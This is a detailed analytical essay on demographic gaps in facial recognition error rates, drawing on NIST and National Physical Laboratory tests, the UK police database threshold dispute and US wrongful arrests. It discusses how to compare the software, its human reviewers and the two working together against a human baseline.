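People recognise faces of their own ethnic group more accurately than faces of other groups, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001), Meissner and Brigham combined the results of 91 samples with nearly 5,000 participants. Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it belonged to their own race, and about 1.56 times as likely to wrongly recognise a new face if it belonged to another race. Because both kinds of error were more common with other-race faces, a difference in how readily people say they recognise a face cannot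 alone explain the effect.

Those experiments tested memory, but the other-race effect also appears in matching. In *The Other-Race Effect Does Not Rely on Memory* (2011), Megreya, White and Burton gave British and Egyptian viewers a matching task, and each group did worse with the other's faces. Viewers who were good with their own group's faces also tended to be good with the other's. An agency that picks its best matchers with a test of white faces will probably get people who are better than average with other faces too, but the gap in accuracy between the two will remain. In *The Limits of Super Recognition* (2019), Bate and colleagues found the effect even in super-recognizers.

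Much less is known about forensic examiners, so we should not assume that training removes the effect. In their 2018 comparison, Phillips and colleagues gave each examiner a single score for all 20 pairs, which cannot show a gap between groups.

A human baseline therefore depends on who is judging and whose faces they judge. If most of an airport's officers are white and most of its travellers are East Asian, an error rate measured on white officers judging white faces will probably be too low for that airport. The agency should report the officers' errors separately for each large group of travellers, and say who the officers were.

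### Why algorithms' errors differ between groups

NIST calls a difference in error rates between groups a demographic differential. It prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

Rates of false matches and missed matches differ between groups for different reasons. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's examples are lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, so it photographs their faces at an angle. A border agency can reduce these errors with better lighting and an adjustable camera.

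Better photographs do much less to reduce false matches, whose rates vary between groups even when the images are excellent. False matches occur mainly because two people's faces are alike. An algorithm may be worse at telling strangers apart in one group, possibly because the developer trained it on too few faces from that group. Pairs of strangers from the group then get higher scores on average, so more of them pass the threshold. The system usually applies the same threshold to everybody because it can't adjust it for each person. To reduce these errors, the owner has to raise the threshold for everyone or buy a better algorithm.

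Testers can accidentally hide a gap in false matches between groups if they set a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false match rate (FMR). The gap would return as soon as the system went into use. Grother has called it wrong to compare groups at a fixed FMR and recommends a fixed threshold, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*.

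NIST published its first large study of these gaps in December 2019. infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019) quotes Grother as saying that he and his colleagues found demographic differentials in most of the algorithms they studied. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which fits the explanation that training data affect these gaps.

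### The gaps in 2026

The gaps remain. In June 2026 Grother showed results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold that gives an overall FMR of 1 in 33,000, using pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries. The table shows five of the results for pairs born in the same country.

| Country of birth of both men | False match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
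| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Ghana had the highest rate of the 22 countries. A Ghanaian man who borrowed a random young compatriot's passport would get past this algorithm about 15 times as often as a Polish man who did the same, and at about 21 times the overall FMR. When one man was Polish and the other Ghanaian, the rate was one in a million or less.

NIST now summarises such results for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The simplest measure is the worst group's FMR divided by the best group's. For the five countries in the table, that is 24,000/1,550, or about 15. Dividing the worst rate by the average of all the groups gives only 1.6 here, because the high rates of Ghana and Vietnam also raise the average. NIST therefore also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, which for these countries is the fifth root of the product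 of the five rates. A few high rates affect this mean less, and the result is 2.3. A supplier could honestly report any of these three numbers for the same algorithm.

Ratios can also make a good algorithm look bad. Suppose one algorithm has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million for one group and 1 in 50,000 for another, a ratio of 20. A second algorithm has rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000, a ratio of 2. The first algorithm has the higher ratio but produces fewer false matches for both groups. NIST has struggled with this problem, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Buyers can avoid it by checking the worst group's error rate as well as the ratio.

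In a database search, each group's error rate also depends on the make-up of the gallery. NIST gives an example in which the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. But the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are with people of the same group and rise in proportion to their number, adjusting for group size changes the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. On that assumption, the software was about equally bad at distinguishing between women within each of these two groups, and East Asian women had the higher error rate mainly because the gallery contained more of them. A police force therefore cannot apply a ratio measured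 on one gallery to its own.

### The British police database

The best-documented case is the Police National Database, which British police forces use to search 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's search software, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in its Corsight test, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

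With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was almost no difference between groups. Differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.90 | Right person found at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
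| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That multiple is very uncertain because the white rate, 0.04%, has a standard error as large as the rate itself, but chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. The rate also differed between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%), so a report that combined the sexes would have made the software look much better for Black women than it was. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

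At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the gap in misses grew. The software missed Black men in 17% of searches and Asian men in 1%. A miss usually helps a suspect, but not the victim or a family looking for a missing relative.

A false positive puts somebody in the gallery at risk of becoming a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory calculated who would wrongly be ranked first if the demographic mix of search pictures matched arrest figures and the threshold was 0.70. White men would make up 69% of the searches but only 29% of the wrong top candidates. The shares would be 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 1% and 9% for Black women.

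These shares come from a gallery with equal numbers of each group. The real database presumably contains far more white men, so searches for white men would have more chances to go wrong, and the gap would be narrower. The laboratory also found that the mix of search pictures can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's own differentials do.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

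Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the gaps. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At the current 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

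Police had reason to object to the higher threshold, because their documents say "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The dispute can't be settled from the two percentages, because they count right and wrong matches together. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches, but the test used good photographs, and the loss on blurred stills from a shop camera would probably be much larger. To estimate how many correct matches they lost, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many pointed to the right person.

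The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the government's *Summary* of the test says that at the police's setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that figure is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. So the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

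By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a wrong match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

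The police also had the option of upgrading their software, besides choosing between two thresholds. They were using version 5.5, released in 2020, while the supplier had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A newer algorithm might have kept more of the leads with smaller gaps between demographic groups. The Home Office has since bought one from IDEMIA, and the government's *Summary* of the tests on it says it can be set to give accurate results with no significant demographic variation.

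The Home Office planned to start operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to go into service that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm police were using was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that forces still had the old software when they were inspected. The inspectors also found that some investigators had relied too heavily on the results, so officers' checks did not always catch the software's mistakes.

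### An average that beats people

Suppose a police force runs 100,000 searches for people who are not in its gallery. Of these searches, 85% are for White people, 9% for Asian people and 6% for Black people. The software has the error rates the laboratory measured at 0.80. Without the software, detectives would pick out a wrong person in 1% of the same cases.

The shares and the 1% are invented. To divide the detectives' errors between groups, suppose also that all the detectives are white and make 1.56 times as many false matches for people from other groups as for white people, as in Meissner and Brigham's memory experiments.

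| Group | Searches | Detectives' error rate | Detectives' errors | Software's error rate | Software's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 85,000 | 0.92% | 784 | 0.04% | 34 |
| Asian | 9,000 | 1.44% | 130 | 4.0% | 360 |
| Black | 6,000 | 1.44% | 86 | 5.5% | 330 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1.00% | 1,000 | 0.72% | 724 |

The software's average error rate is 0.72%, compared with 1% for the detectives, so the force could truthfully say that the software makes 28% fewer mistakes. But errors in searches for white people fall from 784 to 34, while errors in searches for Asian and Black people rise from 216 to 690. Searches for these two groups make up 15% of the total but produce 95% of the software's errors.

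Whether this software is acceptable depends on the rule for comparing it with people.

### Comparing average with average

Under the average rule, the software passes if its overall error rate is no higher than the overall human rate. This is the usual comparison in public debate. Policing Insight, for example, sets the British software's 99% rate of correct identifications against human error rates of over 30% in face-matching tests. (The two figures also come from different tasks.)

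The case for the rule is that every wrongly accused person matters equally. In the example, rejecting the software would mean 276 more errors. The rule is also easy to apply because it needs no data on anyone's ethnicity, age or sex.

The main fault of the average rule is that a large benefit to one group can offset harm to another. The people who bear the extra errors have not agreed to this, and they gain nothing from the improvement for everyone else. The result also depends on the mix of people. In a district that was 40% white, 30% Asian and 30% Black, the same software would have an average error rate of about 2.9%, and the same detectives about 1.2%. The software would be acceptable under the average rule for the country but not for the district.

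### Comparing each group with its own human rate

The group-by-group rule requires the software to do at least as well as people do for every group. In the example, it does so for white people but not for the other groups, where its error rates are about three and four times the detectives'.

A force that follows this rule can tell every group that the software does not leave it worse off. The rule also takes account of the other-race effect because it compares the software with real officers, whereas critics sometimes compare it with an imaginary officer who treats all faces alike.

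But software can also meet this standard while being as unfair as those officers already are. If detectives make three times as many mistakes with Black faces as with white ones, software that does the same will pass. The standard also depends on recruitment, because a force with only white detectives would set an easier target on Black faces than a mixed force would. An agency can reduce this problem by using the best human arrangement it could afford as the baseline, which might include officers from several ethnic groups.

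The rule can also approve software that widens the gap between groups. Suppose a new algorithm cut the error rate from 0.92% to 0.01% for white people and from 1.44% to 1% for Black people. Both groups would be better off, but the ratio between their error rates would rise from about 1.6 to 100. Someone who cares mostly about the number of people harmed should accept this algorithm, but anyone who thinks the police must not expose one group to far more risk than another has a reason to refuse it, at least if an algorithm with more equal error rates is available at a similar price.

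Human error rates are hard to measure in practice. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1.44%, testers need about 200 independent, error-free judgments for each group. A test whose pairs matched the shares in the example would need more than 3,000 different-person pairs to include 200 with Black faces. It is better to include extra pairs from the smaller groups and calculate the overall average afterwards.

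### Holding the worst group to a fixed limit

The worst-group rule requires the error rate of the worst-affected group to stay within a set limit, regardless of the human rate. The National Physical Laboratory applied a version of this rule to Corsight's live system. The laboratory calls the software equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant or make no practical difference to the people affected. It judges practical difference using the College of Policing's guide of 1 in 1,000.

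Black women had the highest rate of false alerts. The laboratory calculates that, at a threshold of 50, the system would wrongly stop about 1 in 375 of them with a watchlist of 18,000 images and about 1 in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory therefore judges the software inequitable at this threshold with the longer list but equitable with the shorter one. No white volunteer set off a false alert at this threshold with either list, so the rule can pass a system even when nearly all the false alerts fall on one group.

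Nobody can meet a fixed limit by finding a weak human baseline. A fixed limit also works for street scanning, where no person does the same job. An agency knows the limit before the test, and the limit protects small groups as well as large ones.

Choosing the limit is difficult. The College offers 1 in 1,000 as a guide for live deployments and does not claim that people do better or worse. In the detectives' example, a limit of 0.1% would reject the software, but it would also reject the detectives, and the force would still need someone to do the work. A limit looser than the human rate would let in software that makes a group worse off. The British government said in November 2026 that it would create an independent body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Such a body could set limits for each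 use, instead of leaving each force to interpret a guide.

The laboratory's version also has a weakness that a regulator should not copy. Software passes when differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant difference, but it had only seven false alerts to analyze. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is about 0.08%, just inside the limit of 0.1%, but the margin of error reaches 0.25%, so the true rate could be within the limit or well outside it. The same caution applies to the statement that IDEMIA's algorithm has settings with no significant variation.

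A stricter version would put the burden of proof on the supplier by passing the software only if the upper end of the margin of error for the worst group is below the limit. For a watchlist of 18,000, the supplier would have to show that the false alert rate with the test's 180,000 images is below 1%. That would take about 300 Black women each walking past once, with no false alerts. The laboratory had only 60, and their repeated walks add little evidence.

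Police forces can also act before a problem is proven. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

An agency can use more than one of these rules, since they guard against different faults. The group-by-group rule stops a new system from making any group worse off than it is now, and the worst-group rule stops the system from merely matching bad human performance. The average can help choose between systems that pass both. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software in the example would not pass both. At 0.90, it made no false positives for any group, and the force would have to decide whether the leads it lost were worth more than the mistakes it avoided.

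## Measuring the reviewer and the algorithm together

The error rates for the Police National Database describe the software alone, but an operator reviews the candidates before any are passed to a detective. The number of innocent people who become suspects therefore depends on both the software and the operator. The same holds at an airport where an officer checks the travellers whom the gate rejects. An agency should judge the software and its human reviewer together unless the software's answer is acted on automatically.

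### The most similar strangers in the database

Reviewing a candidate list is harder than an ordinary matching test, because the software has searched the whole gallery for the faces most like the suspect's. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful operator. A line-up of ten random strangers would almost never include one, but a gallery of 19 million would contain about 190, and a good algorithm would put them at the top of the list. If the suspect is not in the gallery, a better algorithm can therefore make the operator's job harder.

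*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) introduced the candidate-list test that super-recognizers later took, in which people look for one face among eight. The test imitates the work of passport offices, which search their files for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. Cognitec's software chose the faces from more than a million Australian passports. On half of the lists, the researchers then replaced the least similar face with an earlier photograph of the applicant.

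In the first experiment, 36 students had as long as they liked for each list. They were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment included passport staff and set a limit of 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Correct overall | Picked somebody when the applicant was absent | Found the applicant when present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
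| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% | About 55% | About half |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% | About 55% | About half |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | About 30% | About two-thirds |

(The last two columns are estimates from the published scores for accuracy and bias, and may be a few points out.)

Passport staff check an average of 60 lists of possible face matches a day, yet they did no better than people who had never seen one. The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners chose somebody else 20 percentage points less often than the other groups, but they were just as likely to say that the applicant was absent.

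Ageing explains only some of the errors. It makes people overlook a matching face, but participants also made many errors on lists that contained no match. White and colleagues conclude that software searching millions of photographs picks strangers who are easier to mistake for the applicant than those researchers had picked from small collections for earlier tests. This could also explain why participants did better with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), the reverse of the usual other-race effect. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more lookalikes to choose from when it searched for a Caucasian face.

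An agency can't assume these rates hold in daily work. At 55%, an officer with 60 lists a day would flag more than 30 innocent applicants. Perhaps only one application in 400 is fraudulent, so officers presumably answer "absent" much more often at work than they did in the test and miss more fraud. The low-prevalence effect therefore works in the opposite direction here from at a passport desk. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the daily lists to measure how many the staff find.

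They also suggest halving the software's benchmark score to estimate the whole system's accuracy, but their figure of one half combines results from lists with and without the applicant. To get the whole system's true positive identification rate (TPIR), an agency should multiply the software's TPIR by the operator's success rate on lists that include the applicant. If the software listed 90% of fraudulent applicants, reviewers would identify about 45% of all fraudulent applicants and examiners about 60%. Even perfect software would only raise the reviewers' total to about 50%, so this passport office would gain more from better operators than from a better algorithm.

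### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

When the suspect is not in the gallery, the pair implicates an innocent person if the software returns somebody and the operator accepts that person:

pair's false alarm rate = software's FPIR × share of returned lists from which the operator accepts somebody.

The operator's error rate has to be measured on candidates that the software actually returned. An ordinary matching test usually gives too low a rate, because many of the faces that the software wrongly matches also fool the operator.

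| Closest face in the gallery | Searches | Software returns it | Operator would accept it if shown | Both make the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaguely similar | 900 | 18 (2%) | 45 (5%) | 0.9 |
| Very similar | 100 | 82 (82%) | 55 (55%) | 45.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 46 |

Someone who tested the software and the operator separately would find an error rate of 10% for each, multiply them, and expect 1% of the searches, or ten, to implicate an innocent person. The real number is 46, because both make most of their mistakes on the same 100 faces.

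If the software's error rate is a, the operator's is b, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of searches in which both go wrong is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Multiplying works only when r is 0. In the example r is 0.4, which gives 4.6%. If r were 1, the operator would accept every wrong face that the software returned. The Federation of American Scientists says that having a person confirm the result is not enough, partly because software is often more accurate than people, its errors fall on the hard cases, and people may be unable to correct them.

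### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

An operator who knows the software's conclusion may also be influenced by it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labeled as the same person or two different people. Most labels were right. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes on pairs with a wrong label.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) investigated the cause in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, in some cases after seeing a decision about the pair. Seeing a decision moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person, although they trusted people less. It changed how much evidence they wanted before calling two faces a match, but they could still tell matching pairs from non-matching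 ones as well as before, so they had not stopped looking at the faces.

A simple model shows the effect of such a shift. Suppose that a viewer alone is right 82% of the time, about the average on the Glasgow test, and an algorithm is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the strength of the evidence the viewer sees follows a bell curve for each kind of pair.

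| How the viewer uses the algorithm's answer | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Leans towards it by half a standard deviation | 92% | 66% | 91% |
| Gives it exactly the weight it deserves | 99.4% | 23% | 95.6% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 95% |

A viewer who leans towards the algorithm's answer lets through 34% of its wrong answers, up from 18%. The viewer's accuracy still rises from 82% to 91%, because the algorithm is seldom wrong. But the two together do worse than the algorithm alone unless the viewer weighs its answer almost perfectly, and even then they beat it by at most 0.6 percentage points. If both tend to make mistakes on the same faces, the possible gain is even smaller.

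Experiments show much the same pattern. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. The decisions improved people's accuracy, but on average people using the system never did as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and let many wrong ones stand. This happened even when the researchers placed the system's errors on face pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help.

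Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) repeated the exercise with 160 people and a system that was 95% accurate. Those who trusted automation more gained more from its help, as the model would predict for an algorithm this good. Participants' average accuracy was still below the system's, although a few people reached 100%. In Mueller and colleagues' study with London faces, the software got every pair right, which no participant did. People who saw only its yes-or-no decision were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they were more inclined to answer "same" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

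In these studies, people followed wrong answers often enough to matter. The rate depended on the faces and on how good the system was, so an agency cannot apply these figures to its own staff. Most participants were not professionals, and they judged single pairs. An operator with a ranked list gets a stronger hint, because the order shows which face the software scored as the best match.

### Combining judgments that people made alone

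The examiners in the 2018 comparison gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's, and averaging the two did better than either alone. Averaging keeps information that is lost when a rating is reduced to a label. Suppose the algorithm gives +1 on the seven-point scale, leaning slightly towards "same", and an examiner who has noticed a scar gives −3. The average is −1, which is on the examiner's side of the scale. If the examiner had been shown the word "match" at the start, they might have looked less hard for a scar, or might have given only −1, making the average 0.

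Pooling also helps on candidate lists. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, 114 students took screening tests and then reviewed lists like those at the Australian passport office. Choosing the students who did best on the tests raised accuracy by only 7%, and combining several students' answers raised it more. Stricter selection can produce a larger gain than it did here, as the super-recognizers chosen by Dunn and colleagues showed on such lists.

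A police force could copy the experiments by hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and asking the operator to record a judgment before seeing the software's. The operator's judgment would still not be fully independent, because the operator knows the software chose these faces as possible matches. Mixing in lists from searches for people known not to be in the gallery would remind operators that "none of them" is often the right answer.

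### How review fails in police work

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A search with a still from the shop's camera returned 243 photographs, and Robert Williams's old driving licence picture ranked ninth, as Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2024. The man running the search judged it the best match, so he did not just defer to the software's ranking. A detective then put the picture in a photo line-up for a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020.

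Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after police matched him to the photograph on a fake driving licence from the scene of a theft. He had been about 30 miles away. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim also picked her from a photo line-up. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

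The line-ups repeated the software's mistake, although they looked like independent evidence. A face search finds somebody who resembles the person in the picture, and a witness then chooses between that lookalike and several people who resemble that person less. If the witness guesses, an innocent person placed at random in a six-person line-up has about a one in six chance of being picked, but a lookalike's chance is much higher. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that police would hold a line-up after a face search only if they had other evidence connecting the person with the crime.

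Such evidence can be as simple as height. Trevis Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and New York police arrested him in April 2025 in place of a man of about 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. He spent two days in custody. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. No reviewer could have matched that picture reliably, so police should not have searched with it.

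The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) described more in Florida, where police had treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest. New York's Legal Aid Society says it alone has seen seven in five years. These counts are minimums, and they don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many wrong matches police looked into and dropped. They also don't show whether detectives without software would have arrested fewer innocent people.

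On 11 November 2026 HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective facial recognition searches, which start from a recorded picture. Some investigators did not know that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account. Some made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Staff had also searched with blurred pictures and with pictures showing several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still turn up as possible matches.

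"A small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, puts the number of UK police searches at 291,341. If only one in 1,000 led to inappropriate action, about 290 people would still be affected.

Six days later, New York City's Department of Investigation published its findings on the city's police department, the NYPD. NYPD rules require a second member of the team to look at a match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. In about a third of searches by the Intelligence Division, no supervisor gave that approval, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). That share does not cover the roughly 26,000 searches that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section ran in 2025. The investigators found that the NYPD largely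 complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but had gaps in its training, oversight and record keeping.

If supervisors skip some reviews in practice, a test in which they check every match would overstate the accuracy of the real process. Suppose 20% of the matches an operator passes on are wrong when nobody else checks them, and 10% are wrong when a supervisor does. If the supervisor skips a third of them, about 13% are wrong, compared with 10% in the test.

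The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter asking for an investigation, also complained that when one unit finds no match, a second unit searches again. The second search may find the right person, but it also gives the police another chance to pick a wrong one. Suppose the culprit is in neither unit's gallery. If each search would implicate somebody in 10% of such cases, and the errors are independent, the two together would do so in 19%.

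### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bars anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers searches that identify people without their active involvement, such as those that start from a security camera, but not one-to-one checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as those at a passport gate. EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so the rule may not bind the agencies that search most. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed amendments in 2026 that delay it until 2 December 2027.

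A second operator helps less when the same faces fool both people. In the invented example with 1,000 searches, one operator wrongly accepted 46 people. The second operator also has a 55% chance of accepting each very similar face, so about 25 of these errors remain. If the second operator accepted only 10% of the 46, about five would remain. More than 25 would remain if the second operator knew that a colleague had already accepted the match, which is a good reason for the word "separately" in the law.

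The second check can also reject correct matches. If each operator recognises the right person 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so only 64% of the time. A force that adds a reviewer should therefore measure the leads it loses as well as the false alarms it prevents.

### A test with three arms

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should measure how well people and AI systems perform as a team, instead of only comparing them. They propose cheap tests of the system alone for basic screening, simulated people for quick design improvements, and real participants before deployment. They warn that simulated people probably show less fatigue and bias than real people. Fatigue and bias both matter in face matching, so an agency should test with its own staff.

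The test needs a set of searches for which the agency knows the right answer, for example because fingerprints have confirmed who is in each picture. Some of the searches should be for people who are not in the gallery. The agency then runs all the searches in three ways.

| Arm | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | The operator judges the candidates in random order, with no scores or ranks |
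| Algorithm alone | The top candidate counts as the answer if it scores above the threshold |
| Both together | The operator sees everything that the system shows at work |

For one-to-one matching, the person alone simply judges the pair. For a search, the person still depends on the software for the list.

1. Divide the searches into two sets. Half of the operators judge the first set alone and the second with the software's answers, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody then sees the same faces twice, and neither arm gets the easier searches.
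2. Include enough of the software's mistakes. If it errs in 1% of searches, 1,000 searches will contain only about ten. Add more from a larger collection, but give each operator only a few, because operators who see many mistakes will trust the software less than they do at work. Then weight the results back to the normal share.
3. Count false alarms and correct identifications in each arm, the wrong answers that operators followed, the right answers that they overruled, and the time they took.
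4. Average the ratings from the person-alone arm with the algorithm's scores. This shows what independent judgments would achieve, without any further testing.
5. Pass some of the test cases on to supervisors and investigators, without telling them which cases these are, and stop before anyone contacts a member of the public. This shows how often staff skip a check and how often a wrong match would have led to an arrest.

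Suppose a force runs 500 searches for people who are in the gallery and 500 for people who are not, and operators at work see eight candidates regardless of the scores.

| Arm | Right person found, of 500 | Innocent person picked out, of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 350 | 60 |
| Algorithm alone | 450 | 25 |
| Both together | 430 | 35 |

The software clearly helps the operators, but the pair does worse than the software alone on both measures. The counts from step 3 can show why. Suppose the operators accepted 15 of the software's 25 wrong answers and picked a face from each of 20 lists where none had reached the threshold. In the searches for people who were in the gallery, they overruled 30 of the software's 450 right answers and found 10 of the 50 people it had missed.

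The force could then stop showing candidates below the threshold. If the operators otherwise behaved as before, the pair would pick out 15 innocent people instead of 35 and correctly identify 420 people instead of 430. It would make fewer false alarms than the software alone, but also 30 fewer correct identifications. The force should test the new display before relying on these figures, because operators who know that every face has passed a threshold may accept matches more readily. It should also repeat the test after each software update, since a new algorithm changes which strangers appear on the list.

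## How driving and breast screening set their human standard

Lawmakers have had to write a human baseline for self-driving cars into law, and they chose a legal ideal of a driver. Doctors testing AI in breast screening used the current screening process as the baseline they had to set in their trial protocol.

### The average driver and the careful driver

A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a good one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such people drive 10% of all miles and crash ten times per million miles, while everyone else crashes once per million. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would crash about 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a sober, attentive one.

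The law reform commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three safety standards for self-driving cars in a review that ended in 2022. A car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation by the British government's Department for Transport.

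In section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, Parliament required the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

In its consultation, which CMS reports closed on 9 September 2026, the department proposed a standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, and no higher. It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one, and that extra British requirements could delay the cars and their benefits.

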